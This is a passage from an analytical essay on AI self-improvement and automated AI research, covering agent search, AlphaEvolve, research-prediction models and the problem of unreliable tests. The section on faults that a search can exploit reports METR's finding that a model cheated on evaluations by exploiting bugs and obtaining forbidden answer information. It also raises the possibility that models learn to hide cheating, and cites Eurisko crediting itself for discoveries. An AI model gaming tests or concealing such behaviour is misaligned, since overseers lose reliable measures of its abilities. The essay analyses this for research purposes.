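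The rule for choosing parents turned out to be a weakness. In the SWE-bench run, the line of agents that led to the best one included two that scored lower than their parents but had better descendants. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. For example, an agent that solves 50% of tasks may have code that is hard to improve, while one that solves 40% has cleaner code that is easier to build on. A system that picks the highest scorer as the parent would then choose the first agent, even though the second would have better descendants.

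Wang and colleagues' remedy is to judge an agent by the combined results of all its descendants, which biologists would call its clade. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises their theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could do everything a Gödel machine does. In practice a system can only estimate it, by building descendants and testing them. Lenat had met the same difficulty with heuristics, because judging a searcher requires spending computing time on some of its searches. The new method produced better agents than earlier methods had, with less computing time. This made the search faster, but people had designed the new selection rule, and the agents could not change it.

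Some later systems allow more parts of the search to change. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), *Live-SWE-Agent* (2025) modifies its tools while it works on a task instead of between rounds of testing. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the Darwin Gödel Machine's reliance on a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn an agent's failures into instructions for the next change. The Darwin Gödel Machine also assumes that an agent that does its task better will be better at modifying itself. That is reasonable when the task is coding, but an agent that became better at writing poetry would probably be no better at rewriting its own code.

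A hyperagent is a single program containing one part that does the task and another that makes modifications, and it can edit both. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had, even though nobody had tailored them to coding. They also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for training robots, where the earlier system did poorly unless people adapted it. The changes they made to themselves included adding a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked.

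In the most informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still effective at producing better agents. When their two parts were transferred separately, nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes modifications, so the hyperagents had learned something general about how to improve programs. Gains from one setting also added to those from further self-improvement in another.

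This is stronger evidence of a better search than a rising benchmark score would be, but it doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. A program that learns to keep records may search twice as fast from then on, but it can make that improvement only once. Progress would keep accelerating only if the program went on finding similarly valuable improvements to its search, in less and less time. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. They kept the tasks and tests fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents.

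The language model was also fixed, which is probably the most important restriction. The agents could change how they used the model, but not its reasoning ability or knowledge. The Darwin Gödel Machine suggests letting future versions rewrite the code that trains the model, but leaves this out of its experiments because training takes so much computation. A version that retrained a large model in every round would be able to improve much more, but each round could take months instead of hours.

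## Language models as guides for the search

The language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine supplies some of the knowledge that people once supplied by narrowing the design space. Other systems use language models in the same way to search for better algorithms and training methods. The model proposes changes, often using a method that worked on a similar problem, and another program tests and scores each one. The best results go into the model's next prompt so that it can build on them.

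### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced a search of this kind, FunSearch, in 2023. Its language model wrote single functions in computer code, which helped to produce new and provably correct results on an open mathematical problem. The company announced a more general successor, which can rewrite entire codebases, in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A search with AlphaEvolve works like this:

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a program to start from, and writes an evaluator, which runs candidate programs and scores them.
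2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. Two of Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. The faster one contributes a wide range of ideas, and the more capable one contributes better-considered ones.
4. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
5. AlphaEvolve adds the best working programs to its database and returns to step 2.

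The database must stay varied, or it will fill up with near copies of one good program and the search will get stuck at a local optimum. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system can prevent this by keeping several separate populations, or by keeping good programs of different lengths and complexities.

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computing and AI training:

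| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain that Google DeepMind reports |
|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources |
| A matrix calculation used in training Gemini | 23% faster |
| Gemini's training as a whole | 1% shorter, because of the faster matrix calculation |
| FlashAttention, a widely used part of language-model code | Up to 32.5% faster |

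AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so when it speeds up Gemini's training, it contributes to its own improvement. The effect is small, though. If a 23% speedup of one calculation shortened training by only 1%, that calculation had taken up about 5% of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have been only about 5% shorter. Halving the training time would take 69 successive improvements of 1% each.

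The savings in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind estimates that optimising a calculation of this kind used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's cache, a job that had taken people months. By then, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next AI chips.

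The company chose to publicise these successes. Its results in mathematics are more informative because they cover a whole set of problems. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. The method doesn't seem to depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system of the same type matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

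People still have to decide what the search should aim for. Google DeepMind says it could set up most of the mathematical experiments with AlphaEvolve within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions. They often learned what they needed to specify only after seeing the first results.

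### Guided search in AI research

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, applied the same approach to open-ended problems in AI. A language model describes ideas in ordinary English and writes the code for them, and the system then runs the experiments and reports the results. The two tasks were to speed up the training of a small language model with 124 million parameters and to improve the reinforcement learning that teaches a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems.

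After the first round, the model wrote some proposals by combining ideas that had worked, and made others deliberately different from earlier ones. The table shows the best results within ten rounds.

| Task | Starting point | Guided search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems (higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the small language model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

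In mathematics, the search did about as well as the best student in a graduate course at Stanford, who set the human result. It was far behind the human result for training time, which is the record in a public contest. The search cut training time by slightly less than half, while contestants have halved it about four times.

Good ideas were much easier to find among the language models' suggestions than among the random programs of *AutoML-Zero*. When Si and colleagues asked leading models for 50 ideas each, every model produced at least one that beat the starting point. Much of this advantage comes from starting with working code, as Lion's search did. A better test of the feedback is to compare the search with the same model proposing ideas without seeing results. With 240 ideas each on the training-time task, the search did considerably better.

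Anthropic has its own task in which a model must make training code run faster. By the company's figures, its models made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A 52-fold speedup implies that the original code was far from efficient, so the company couldn't expect similar gains on code that its engineers have already optimised. Chan and colleagues cite a case from less routine research, in which AI systems working autonomously found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did.

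*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests agents on post-training, a larger part of AI development. Post-training turns a base model, which has learned to predict text, into a useful assistant. The agent gets a base model, a benchmark to improve its score on and ten hours with one GPU. It has to find or create training data, choose a method and run the training. In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions of the models.

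Newer agents have come closer. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score of a base model called Qwen3-4B from 4.5% to 36.5%. The developer's version scored 44.8%, so the agent closed about four-fifths of the gap, although results for one base model can't be compared directly with the March averages. The agent's version did better than the developer's at using software tools (93.5% against 84.0%) but far worse on open-ended requests (13.6% against 49.2%).

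These comparisons favour the agents in one way, because an agent trains for one benchmark at a time, while the developer's model has to do well at many tasks. But the developers presumably used far more compute than the agents' ten hours on one GPU. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that other researchers have raised the agents' scores by organising the agents' work for them. One system arranges an agent's attempts to find good data in a tree and records what the agent learned from each attempt. RSI-Dojo generates practice tasks so that a model can learn to do post-training well with less such help.

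### Predicting results before running experiments

A guide could save even more time if it could predict which ideas will fail before anyone tests them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two competing ideas from a conference paper would do better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and let it search for related papers, then tested it on 1,585 pairs. At least one idea in each test pair was newer than the model's original training data.

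The fine-tuned model was right 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues describe untuned models as no better than random guessing, which may be slightly unfair. They asked each model twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored only about 25%.

They also compared their system with 25 experts, who voted in groups of five on 45 pairs from language research. The system got 29 pairs right and the experts got 22, no better than chance. Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers raised the experts' score only to 27. The sample was small, and the experts might have done better if they had spent more than about nine minutes on each pair. The 77% result is more reliable, but it comes from ideas that researchers had thought worth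 publishing or comparing with their own. On a small set of unpublished ideas, the system's accuracy was 63.6%.

An invented example shows how much such a guide can help. Suppose that one idea in ten works, and that a model correctly classifies 77% of the good ideas and 77% of the bad ones. If researchers test only the ideas it classifies as good, about 27% of them work. They need fewer than four tests for each success instead of ten, though they miss 23% of the good ideas. If only one idea in a million works, they still need about 300,000 tests for each success. Forecasts this accurate can speed up research among ideas that are already promising, but they can't make it practical to search a design space where almost nothing works.

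Forecasts may improve as AI systems run more experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on records of more than 2,600 experiments in nine areas of AI research, which used over 171,000 GPU-hours. When models had access to lessons from earlier experiments in the same area, their rankings of untested changes agreed better with the real results. The rank correlation rose by 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. These lessons often helped more than switching to a different model or letting the model reason for longer.

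The forecasts also improved the search. With a fixed number of experiments, the best gain was 15.8% larger when the model had lessons from the same area, and 11.6% larger when it had lessons from other areas. These lessons are the kind of knowledge that Wolpert and Macready's theorem requires, because they match the search to problems that resemble earlier ones. They also create a small feedback loop, in which each experiment slightly improves the next choice.

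### Running out of different ideas

A language model that draws on existing knowledge may keep returning to the same part of it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a model write 4,000 ideas on a topic, and only about 200 were distinct. In the draws model, the rest count as repeats, which can't raise the best result.

Feedback from experiments didn't fully solve this problem. In the later work by Si and colleagues, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early. Sonnet's best result on the mathematics task came in the second round, when it found that a simpler training rule worked better than the standard one, and it spent the remaining rounds adjusting that simpler rule. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may keep finding better ideas for longer.

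Si and colleagues then tried to train a model to have better ideas, using reinforcement learning with the result of each experiment as the reward. The average idea improved, but the best idea in each round did not. On the training-time task, 51 of the first 128 ideas were versions of the same two simple changes, and by the end of training 119 of 128 were. The model also wrote shorter chains of reasoning before each idea. Longer reasoning tended to produce complicated ideas, whose code was more likely to fail and earn a reward of zero.

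The reward caused this narrowing because it favoured a high average score, while a search needs only one excellent result. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.3, while a bold one has a 5% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. Bold ideas average only 0.05, so training teaches the model to avoid them, even though a batch of 128 would almost certainly include at least one that scores 1.

GPT-5's ideas for the small language model show the same pattern. Si and colleagues tested each idea in a training run and measured the model's prediction error. Changes to existing settings gave an average error of 3.25 and a best of 3.195. New algorithms were much worse on average, at 3.89, but the best reached 3.170, so a system that learned to prefer the safer changes to existing settings would have missed the best result.

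Some research has no score that a program can calculate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents using Claude Opus 4.8 on this kind of research, giving them the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, though they suggest that running experiments competently is a different skill from producing research that specialists accept.

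### Patel and Ord on mathematics

The podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI systems can transform AI research without that second skill. He bases his argument on recent progress in mathematics (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By late 2026, they were producing hundreds of results that specialists had sought for years, and OpenAI claimed that one of its models had taken 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize.

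Patel attributes this progress to great persistence and an ability to connect ideas from different fields. He accepts that it has mostly come in parts of mathematics where answers are easy to verify, but he thinks this limitation matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so a long list of settled conjectures is useful to them mainly if it leads to new concepts. AI companies want methods that make training more efficient or models more capable, and they can use a method without knowing why it works. Patiently trying known ideas in new combinations could therefore be far more useful to them than to mathematicians.

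Patel's main example is the transformer. He reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented it two years earlier. Researchers already knew that attention, which lets a model relate distant parts of a text, could carry information across long sequences and make training easier to run in parallel. If many useful combinations of known ideas remain untried, an automated workforce could find them quickly. Patel expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

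The transformer example is plausible, but it depends on hindsight. If a designer can use or leave out each of thirty techniques, there are about a billion combinations, and knowing that one of them was the transformer makes it seem easier to find than it was. As with Jones's recipes, the designer has to reject most of the combinations without testing them.

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, an August 2026 essay that Patel quotes, Ord argues that choosing what to investigate is a large part of mathematical work. More mathematical statements fit on a single line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still run out of time before it reached the interesting ones if it had no way to choose where to look. Being able to judge a question once it was written down wouldn't be enough either, because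 there are too many to judge. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

Patel replies that AI systems have solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. But people had already chosen that problem and spent decades explaining why it mattered. People have also chosen the overall question for AI research, which is how to build a more capable model with less computation, but a searcher must still decide which of countless possible changes to test. Ord compares finding questions in mathematics to finding hypotheses in science, so his point applies to AI research even if nobody needs a new question.

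The experiments suggest that language models have some of this ability. A model that finds an improvement among 50 ideas has avoided an enormous number of useless ones. Si and colleagues also noticed that several of the models' ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models had no search tool. Human researchers had recently considered these ideas worth pursuing. But all of them were changes to existing methods, and Ord thinks the most important work in mathematics is opening new fields.

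Ord argues that the returns to proving theorems within one field diminish fairly quickly, after perhaps a few decades, and that new fields restore them. Probability theory, for example, gave mathematicians questions they previously couldn't express. Euclid could have understood the basic ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. If AI research works the same way, persistent search could make progress very fast at first and then exhaust the current approach. Further progress would require a new approach, much as it requires new ingredients in Jones's model.

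Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI systems can ask important questions, partly because nobody has a good test for it. Without such a test, developers also have no reward for training the skill directly. He adds that AI systems may acquire it soon.

### The cost of checking an answer

Even where persistence is enough, a search can't go faster than its tests allow. Mathematics has an unusually good test, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, however long the proof is. In November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the report is right, a computer had checked a proof far too long for any person to read. People still need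 to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. OpenAI has also warned that those of its recent results that lack a formal proof could contain errors.

AI researchers have no equivalent of a proof checker for most of what they want to know. The table compares four kinds of test.

| Question | Test | Cost of one test | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | Formal proof checker | Some computing time | The statement is true |
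| Does this program give a better bound on how fast matrices can be multiplied? | Run the program, then check the final result with exact arithmetic | About 5 GPU-hours, plus the final check | The bound is correct |
| Does this change help a small language model? | A 25-minute training run on 8 GPUs | About 3.3 GPU-hours | It helped that model on that data |
| Does this change help a full-size model? | A full training run | Three months or more on a large cluster | It helped the model that matters |

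The second row comes from *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) and the third from Si and colleagues. A test costs about the same in both, so cost alone doesn't separate mathematics from AI research. The matrix bound will not turn out to fail for larger matrices, but a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas work for larger models or other data. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how well small experiments predict results at the largest scale, though researchers can already make some useful extrapolations from very small ones.

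After Patel's essay appeared, critics, including Cindy Wu, raised a related objection. Wu argued that most of the work lies in defining a score that captures what people want and creating the data to go with it, and that improving the score is easier. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that the first stage of training already has such a score, which is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He also suggests broader tests, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a system trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

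Patel and a student, Jerry Han, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in this first stage than better model designs did. The main improvements in data were better ways to filter text and generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other subjects, so Patel expects AI systems to be able to automate it too.

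This is a good answer to the claim that AI research has no measurable goals, but the measurements can still take a lot of computation. The test with texts from before 1700 requires training a new system for each attempt. Prediction error is easy to calculate once a model exists, but finding out whether a new method lowers it at full size still takes a full-size training run. Some ideas take even longer to judge. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the mathematics educator, Patel raises the possibility that verifying a conceptual breakthrough in mathematics can take a century.

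Unreliable tests also limit the benefit of generating more ideas. Suppose that one idea in a hundred would help a full-size model, and that 90% of those ideas pass a small experiment, along with 10% of the rest. Of 10,000 ideas, 90 good ones and 990 bad ones would pass, so only one in twelve of the ideas that pass would be good. If an automated workforce produced a hundred times as many ideas, a hundred times as many would pass, but still only one in twelve of those would be good. Mathematicians can keep every proof that passes a proof checker, because no invalid proofs pass, but AI researchers would still have to use slower and more expensive tests to find the 90 good ideas among the 1,080 that passed.

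## Misleading tests: noise, cheating and gains that shrink at scale

A search keeps whichever design scores highest, but a high score can come from a good design, luck or a fault in the test. The more designs a search tries, the more often it will find a lucky score or a fault. A faster search therefore needs a better test, or it will spend much of its extra effort finding the test's errors.

### Luck in the winning score

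Training the same network twice rarely gives exactly the same result, because the starting weights and the order of the data are usually random. If a researcher tests 1,000 changes that do nothing, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of them will look about 3.2 standard errors better than no change. A worthless change does that well less than once in a thousand tests, so the result would be strong evidence if the researcher had tested only one change, but luck alone would produce it as the best of 1,000.

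In practice some changes help and others do harm. If the real effects vary as much as the noise does, half of the variation in the scores is real, so about half of the winner's measured gain should vanish on a retest. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for how much the winner's score overstates its real gain, on average:

(1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, where n is the number of candidates (κ is 3.2 for 1,000 candidates). The formula assumes that earlier rounds of the search have not used the same test data. Statisticians call the effect the optimizer's curse.

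The winner may still be the best choice available, even if its score is too high. The greater danger is a loop that accepts any change that seems to improve on the current version. A change that does harm equal to one standard error still passes the test 16% of the time. When it passes, it looks on average about half a standard error better than the current version, although it is one standard error worse. If most proposals are harmful, such a loop can damage a system while appearing to improve it steadily.

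One remedy is to repeat each test and average the results, but every repeat uses compute that could have tested another idea. The table compares ways to divide a budget of 1,000 tests. It again assumes that the noise in a single test varies as much as the real effects, and it shows gains in standard deviations of those effects.

| Changes tried | Tests of each | Winner's measured gain | Winner's expected real gain |
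|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 2 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 250 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Repeating each test a few times leads to a slightly better choice and a much more accurate estimate of how good that choice is. With too many repeats, the search covers so few changes that it misses the best ones. It usually takes fewer tests to try every change once and then retest only those that scored best.

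AI agents don't yet strike this balance well. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), agents had 60 noisy measurements to find a good sequence of letters, and they used 75% to 96% of them to remeasure earlier candidates. Simple scripted rules used a quarter of their measurements this way and found better sequences. The agents were good at picking the best candidate they had tried, but they had tried too few.

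Agents can also accept results on too little evidence. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents look for ways to forecast investment returns, and found that they often reported a pattern in data that contained none. Each agent chose both which forecasting models to try and how much evidence was enough. When the instructions named a significance level, three commercial agents reported fewer false patterns but missed more real ones. An agent using a stricter threshold can't avoid that trade-off unless it also collects more data.

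### Research agents on MLE-bench

MLE-bench measures how well agents do machine-learning work by entering them in 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran several agents on 22 of these competitions, with 24 hours and one GPU for each attempt. The agents judged their programs by a validation score, calculated on examples held back from training. Whether an agent's final program would have won a medal depended on its score on a separate test set, which the agent couldn't see.

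An agent called AIDE kept raising its validation score throughout the 24 hours, but its real performance levelled off and even fell slightly. Across the agents, choosing the final program by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. That figure somewhat overstates the possible gain from a better selection rule, because a program can also score well on the test set by luck. Submitting the three programs with the highest validation scores and counting the best of them gained about 10 points, but an agent can do this only if it is allowed three attempts at the final test.

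Toledo and colleagues also studied each agent's search method and operators separately. The search method selects which earlier program to work on next, and the operators are the instructions for writing, debugging, improving or combining programs. Greedy search always works on the highest-scoring program, while tree search and evolutionary search sometimes return to weaker ones. With AIDE's operators, the choice of search method made almost no difference. With the same language model and greedy search, better operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Replacing greedy search with tree search then raised it to about 47%.

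So a more sophisticated search helped only when the agent could propose useful changes, and even then it helped less than the better proposals had. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks and found that a simple greedy agent did nearly as well as the best tree search. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks with many possible improvements, while broader searches tended to do better when improvements were rare.

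In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) returned to the gap between validation and test scores. Several of them had worked on the earlier study, and they now suspected that the agents' scores were too noisy to show the real differences between search methods. Each agent had scored its own programs and could divide the data differently every time, so a program could win because of an easy division. Bugs also gave some programs perfect scores, which no later program could beat.

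The new system divided the data once, hid the answers from the agents and scored every program in a separate environment. These measures raised performance by 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and by 18.4 after 72, where one percentile point means overtaking 1% of the human competitors. They also let the agents keep improving between 24 and 72 hours, whereas agents without them made no progress in that time.

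The agents could train on only 80% of the data, because the system kept 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final program. Programs chosen with the second 10% did only slightly better than programs chosen with the first, so the agents had not yet started to fit their programs to the hidden examples that guided the search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that agents with more compute could still do this.

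Agents have improved quickly despite these problems. The system in *Pro² Agent* (2026) won medals in 57 of the 75 competitions (76%) in a single run, with 48 hours for each competition. The paper compares it only with systems that did not use feedback from the test set.

Held-out data gives less protection when the score comes from a model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) studies cases in which a statistical model estimates how well a decision rule would have worked. Even with data from a randomised trial, fitting that model on separate data ruled out false gains only under strict assumptions about the model. AI developers run a similar risk when they use one language model to grade another's answers, because a search can find answers that the grader overrates, even on new questions.

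### Faults that a search can exploit

A lucky score usually falls when the researcher repeats the test, but a program that exploits a fault in the test scores just as well every time. Suppose one program in 1,000 exploits such a fault and gets a perfect score. A search that tries ten programs has a 1% chance of including one. With 1,000 programs the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost 100%. Once the search finds such a program, it will rank that program above every one that works as intended. One of the first new rules in Eurisko used a similar shortcut, recording itself as the source of other rules' discoveries.

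In June 2026, cheating made it almost impossible to measure how capable a leading model was. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some cases, the model obtained information about the expected answer that it wasn't supposed to have.

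| How METR treats the cheating it detected | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure, the standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three use the same attempts. It isn't obvious how to count attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them all as failures could make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure. Leaving them out avoids both errors but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

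METR considers none of the three figures reliable. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Even the lowest estimate could be too high, because any cheating METR missed counts as a success. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a change in wording could look like a change in ability. A developer can fix each fault after discovering it, but this takes time, and a model that seems to cheat less may have learned to hide it.

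A solution can also pass a test without cheating and still be wrong. The coding agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine improved on SWE-bench, where a solution counts as correct if it passes automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined solutions that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for a checked set of these problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions.

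The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* adds that four experienced developers, who maintain three of the projects in the benchmark, reviewed 296 solutions for the study. Many of their rejections were for functional errors, not style. The agents couldn't revise their work after comments, as a human contributor normally would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what the agents can do.

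These results cast more doubt on the level of a benchmark score than on its growth. If maintainers would always accept half of the solutions that pass, an agent that goes from 20% to 50% on the tests goes from 10% to 25% by their standard, the same proportional gain. The trend is misleading only if the accepted share changes. That share could fall if agents learn to satisfy the tests without fixing the problem, or rise if they learn to write better code. Human reviewers can find out which is happening, but they are much slower than automated tests, so a search that needed their approval at every step would lose most of its speed.

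### Gains that grow with scale

Even a test free of noise and cheating can mislead if it uses a small model. Researchers often describe a method's improvement with a single number, such as "twice as efficient", but that number may depend on how much compute they use.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of past progress. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period, starting from the LSTM, a common network for language before the Transformer.

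At small scale, all the tested changes together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their individual gains would give a factor of 21.7, so several of the changes must have overlapped. An automated search that tests changes one at a time would overstate its total progress in the same way. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements that the experiments left out, such as better data, still gives a total gain of less than 100 times.

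Scale seems to explain the rest. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models at a higher level of performance, which takes more compute to reach, the modern Transformer was 29 times as efficient as the LSTM instead of 7.9 times. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. Two innovations account for 88% of this gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes 3.7.

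The largest model in the experiments behind these figures had 29 million parameters, so the evidence that small tests mislead is itself extrapolated a long way from small tests. The two innovations would still account for most of the gain if the difference between the two trends were 25% larger or smaller than measured, but the total is sensitive to how well the LSTMs were trained. A factor of 6.5 beyond the 3,360 also remains unexplained. It might come from better data or from many small improvements that the researchers did not test.

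*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the estimate of 22,000, found that new methods had a negligible effect on how fast performance improves with compute. It fitted equations to the published results of many historical models, which differed in many ways at once. Gundlach and colleagues changed one thing at a time, which gives better evidence of cause, but they worked at a much smaller scale than the historical models.

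If they are right, progress with a fixed amount of compute has been much slower than the usual figures suggest, and estimates of r that rely on those figures are too high. They put the gain since 2012 at a small fixed budget at perhaps a factor of 20, or a little over four doublings, while the 22,000-fold estimate implies more than 14. Some of the apparent progress required no new ideas, because existing innovations became more valuable as developers trained larger models. The growth rate also depends on which older model is used as the baseline. The efficiency of newer Transformers grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

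*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows what this could mean for an explosion driven by software alone. The usual model multiplies the quality of the algorithms, A, by the training compute, T, to get a model's capability, C:

C = A · T

In an extreme version of scale-dependent progress, the equation is instead

C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing. However good automated researchers were at inventing algorithms, they would have to wait for more compute.

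The same paper suggests another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large scales because their compute was growing. If it had been fixed, they might have looked for and found other improvements. Past data can't settle this, since compute grew throughout the period. A fixed compute budget can also be large. AI companies already train very large models, and a new method that works best at that scale could bring them a large gain without any new chips.

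They might lack a way to recognise the method without using much compute. For example, a hypothetical new method might need 20% more compute than the old one in a small test, but double its relative efficiency with every hundredfold increase in compute. In a run 10,000 times as large, it would need only 30% as much compute as the old method, but a search that relied on the small test would have rejected it.

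### Gains that shrink with scale

Small tests can also make a method look better than it is. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers, including several whose inventors had described them as 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. The researchers trained models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and measured speed by how much training data each optimiser needed to reach the same prediction error.

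Much of the claimed advantage came from weak comparisons. In one widely used set-up, adjusting only AdamW's learning rate made it up to twice as fast. Once the researchers had tuned every optimiser carefully, none was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones achieved this speed-up on the smallest models, but were only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved average scores on practical benchmarks. If the trend continued, one of them, Muon, would be slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters. Lion, the product of an automated search, roughly matched AdamW but fell further behind as the models grew.

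Wen, Hall and colleagues trained no models larger than 1.2 billion parameters, so the prediction for seven billion could be wrong. The developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, chose a variant of Muon, presumably because they expected it to help. The amount of training data also matters. The best optimisers gained more over AdamW when the models trained on more data, and Muon, the best with ordinary amounts of data, lost its lead to others when there was eight times as much.

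Stopping a test too early can be as misleading as using too small a model. The ranking of optimisers sometimes changed in the last part of training, as the learning rate fell. An automated researcher that stopped every run halfway to save compute could therefore choose the wrong optimiser, even with a model of the right size.

### Testing in stages and extrapolating

Researchers can limit these errors without running every test at full size. They can start with many small tests and give only the successful ideas a larger one. Take the earlier example, in which 100 of 10,000 ideas are good and a small experiment passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the rest. If the tests have three stages with the same error rates, and each test costs ten times as much as one in the stage before, the results are:

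| Stage | Ideas tested | Cost of each test | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
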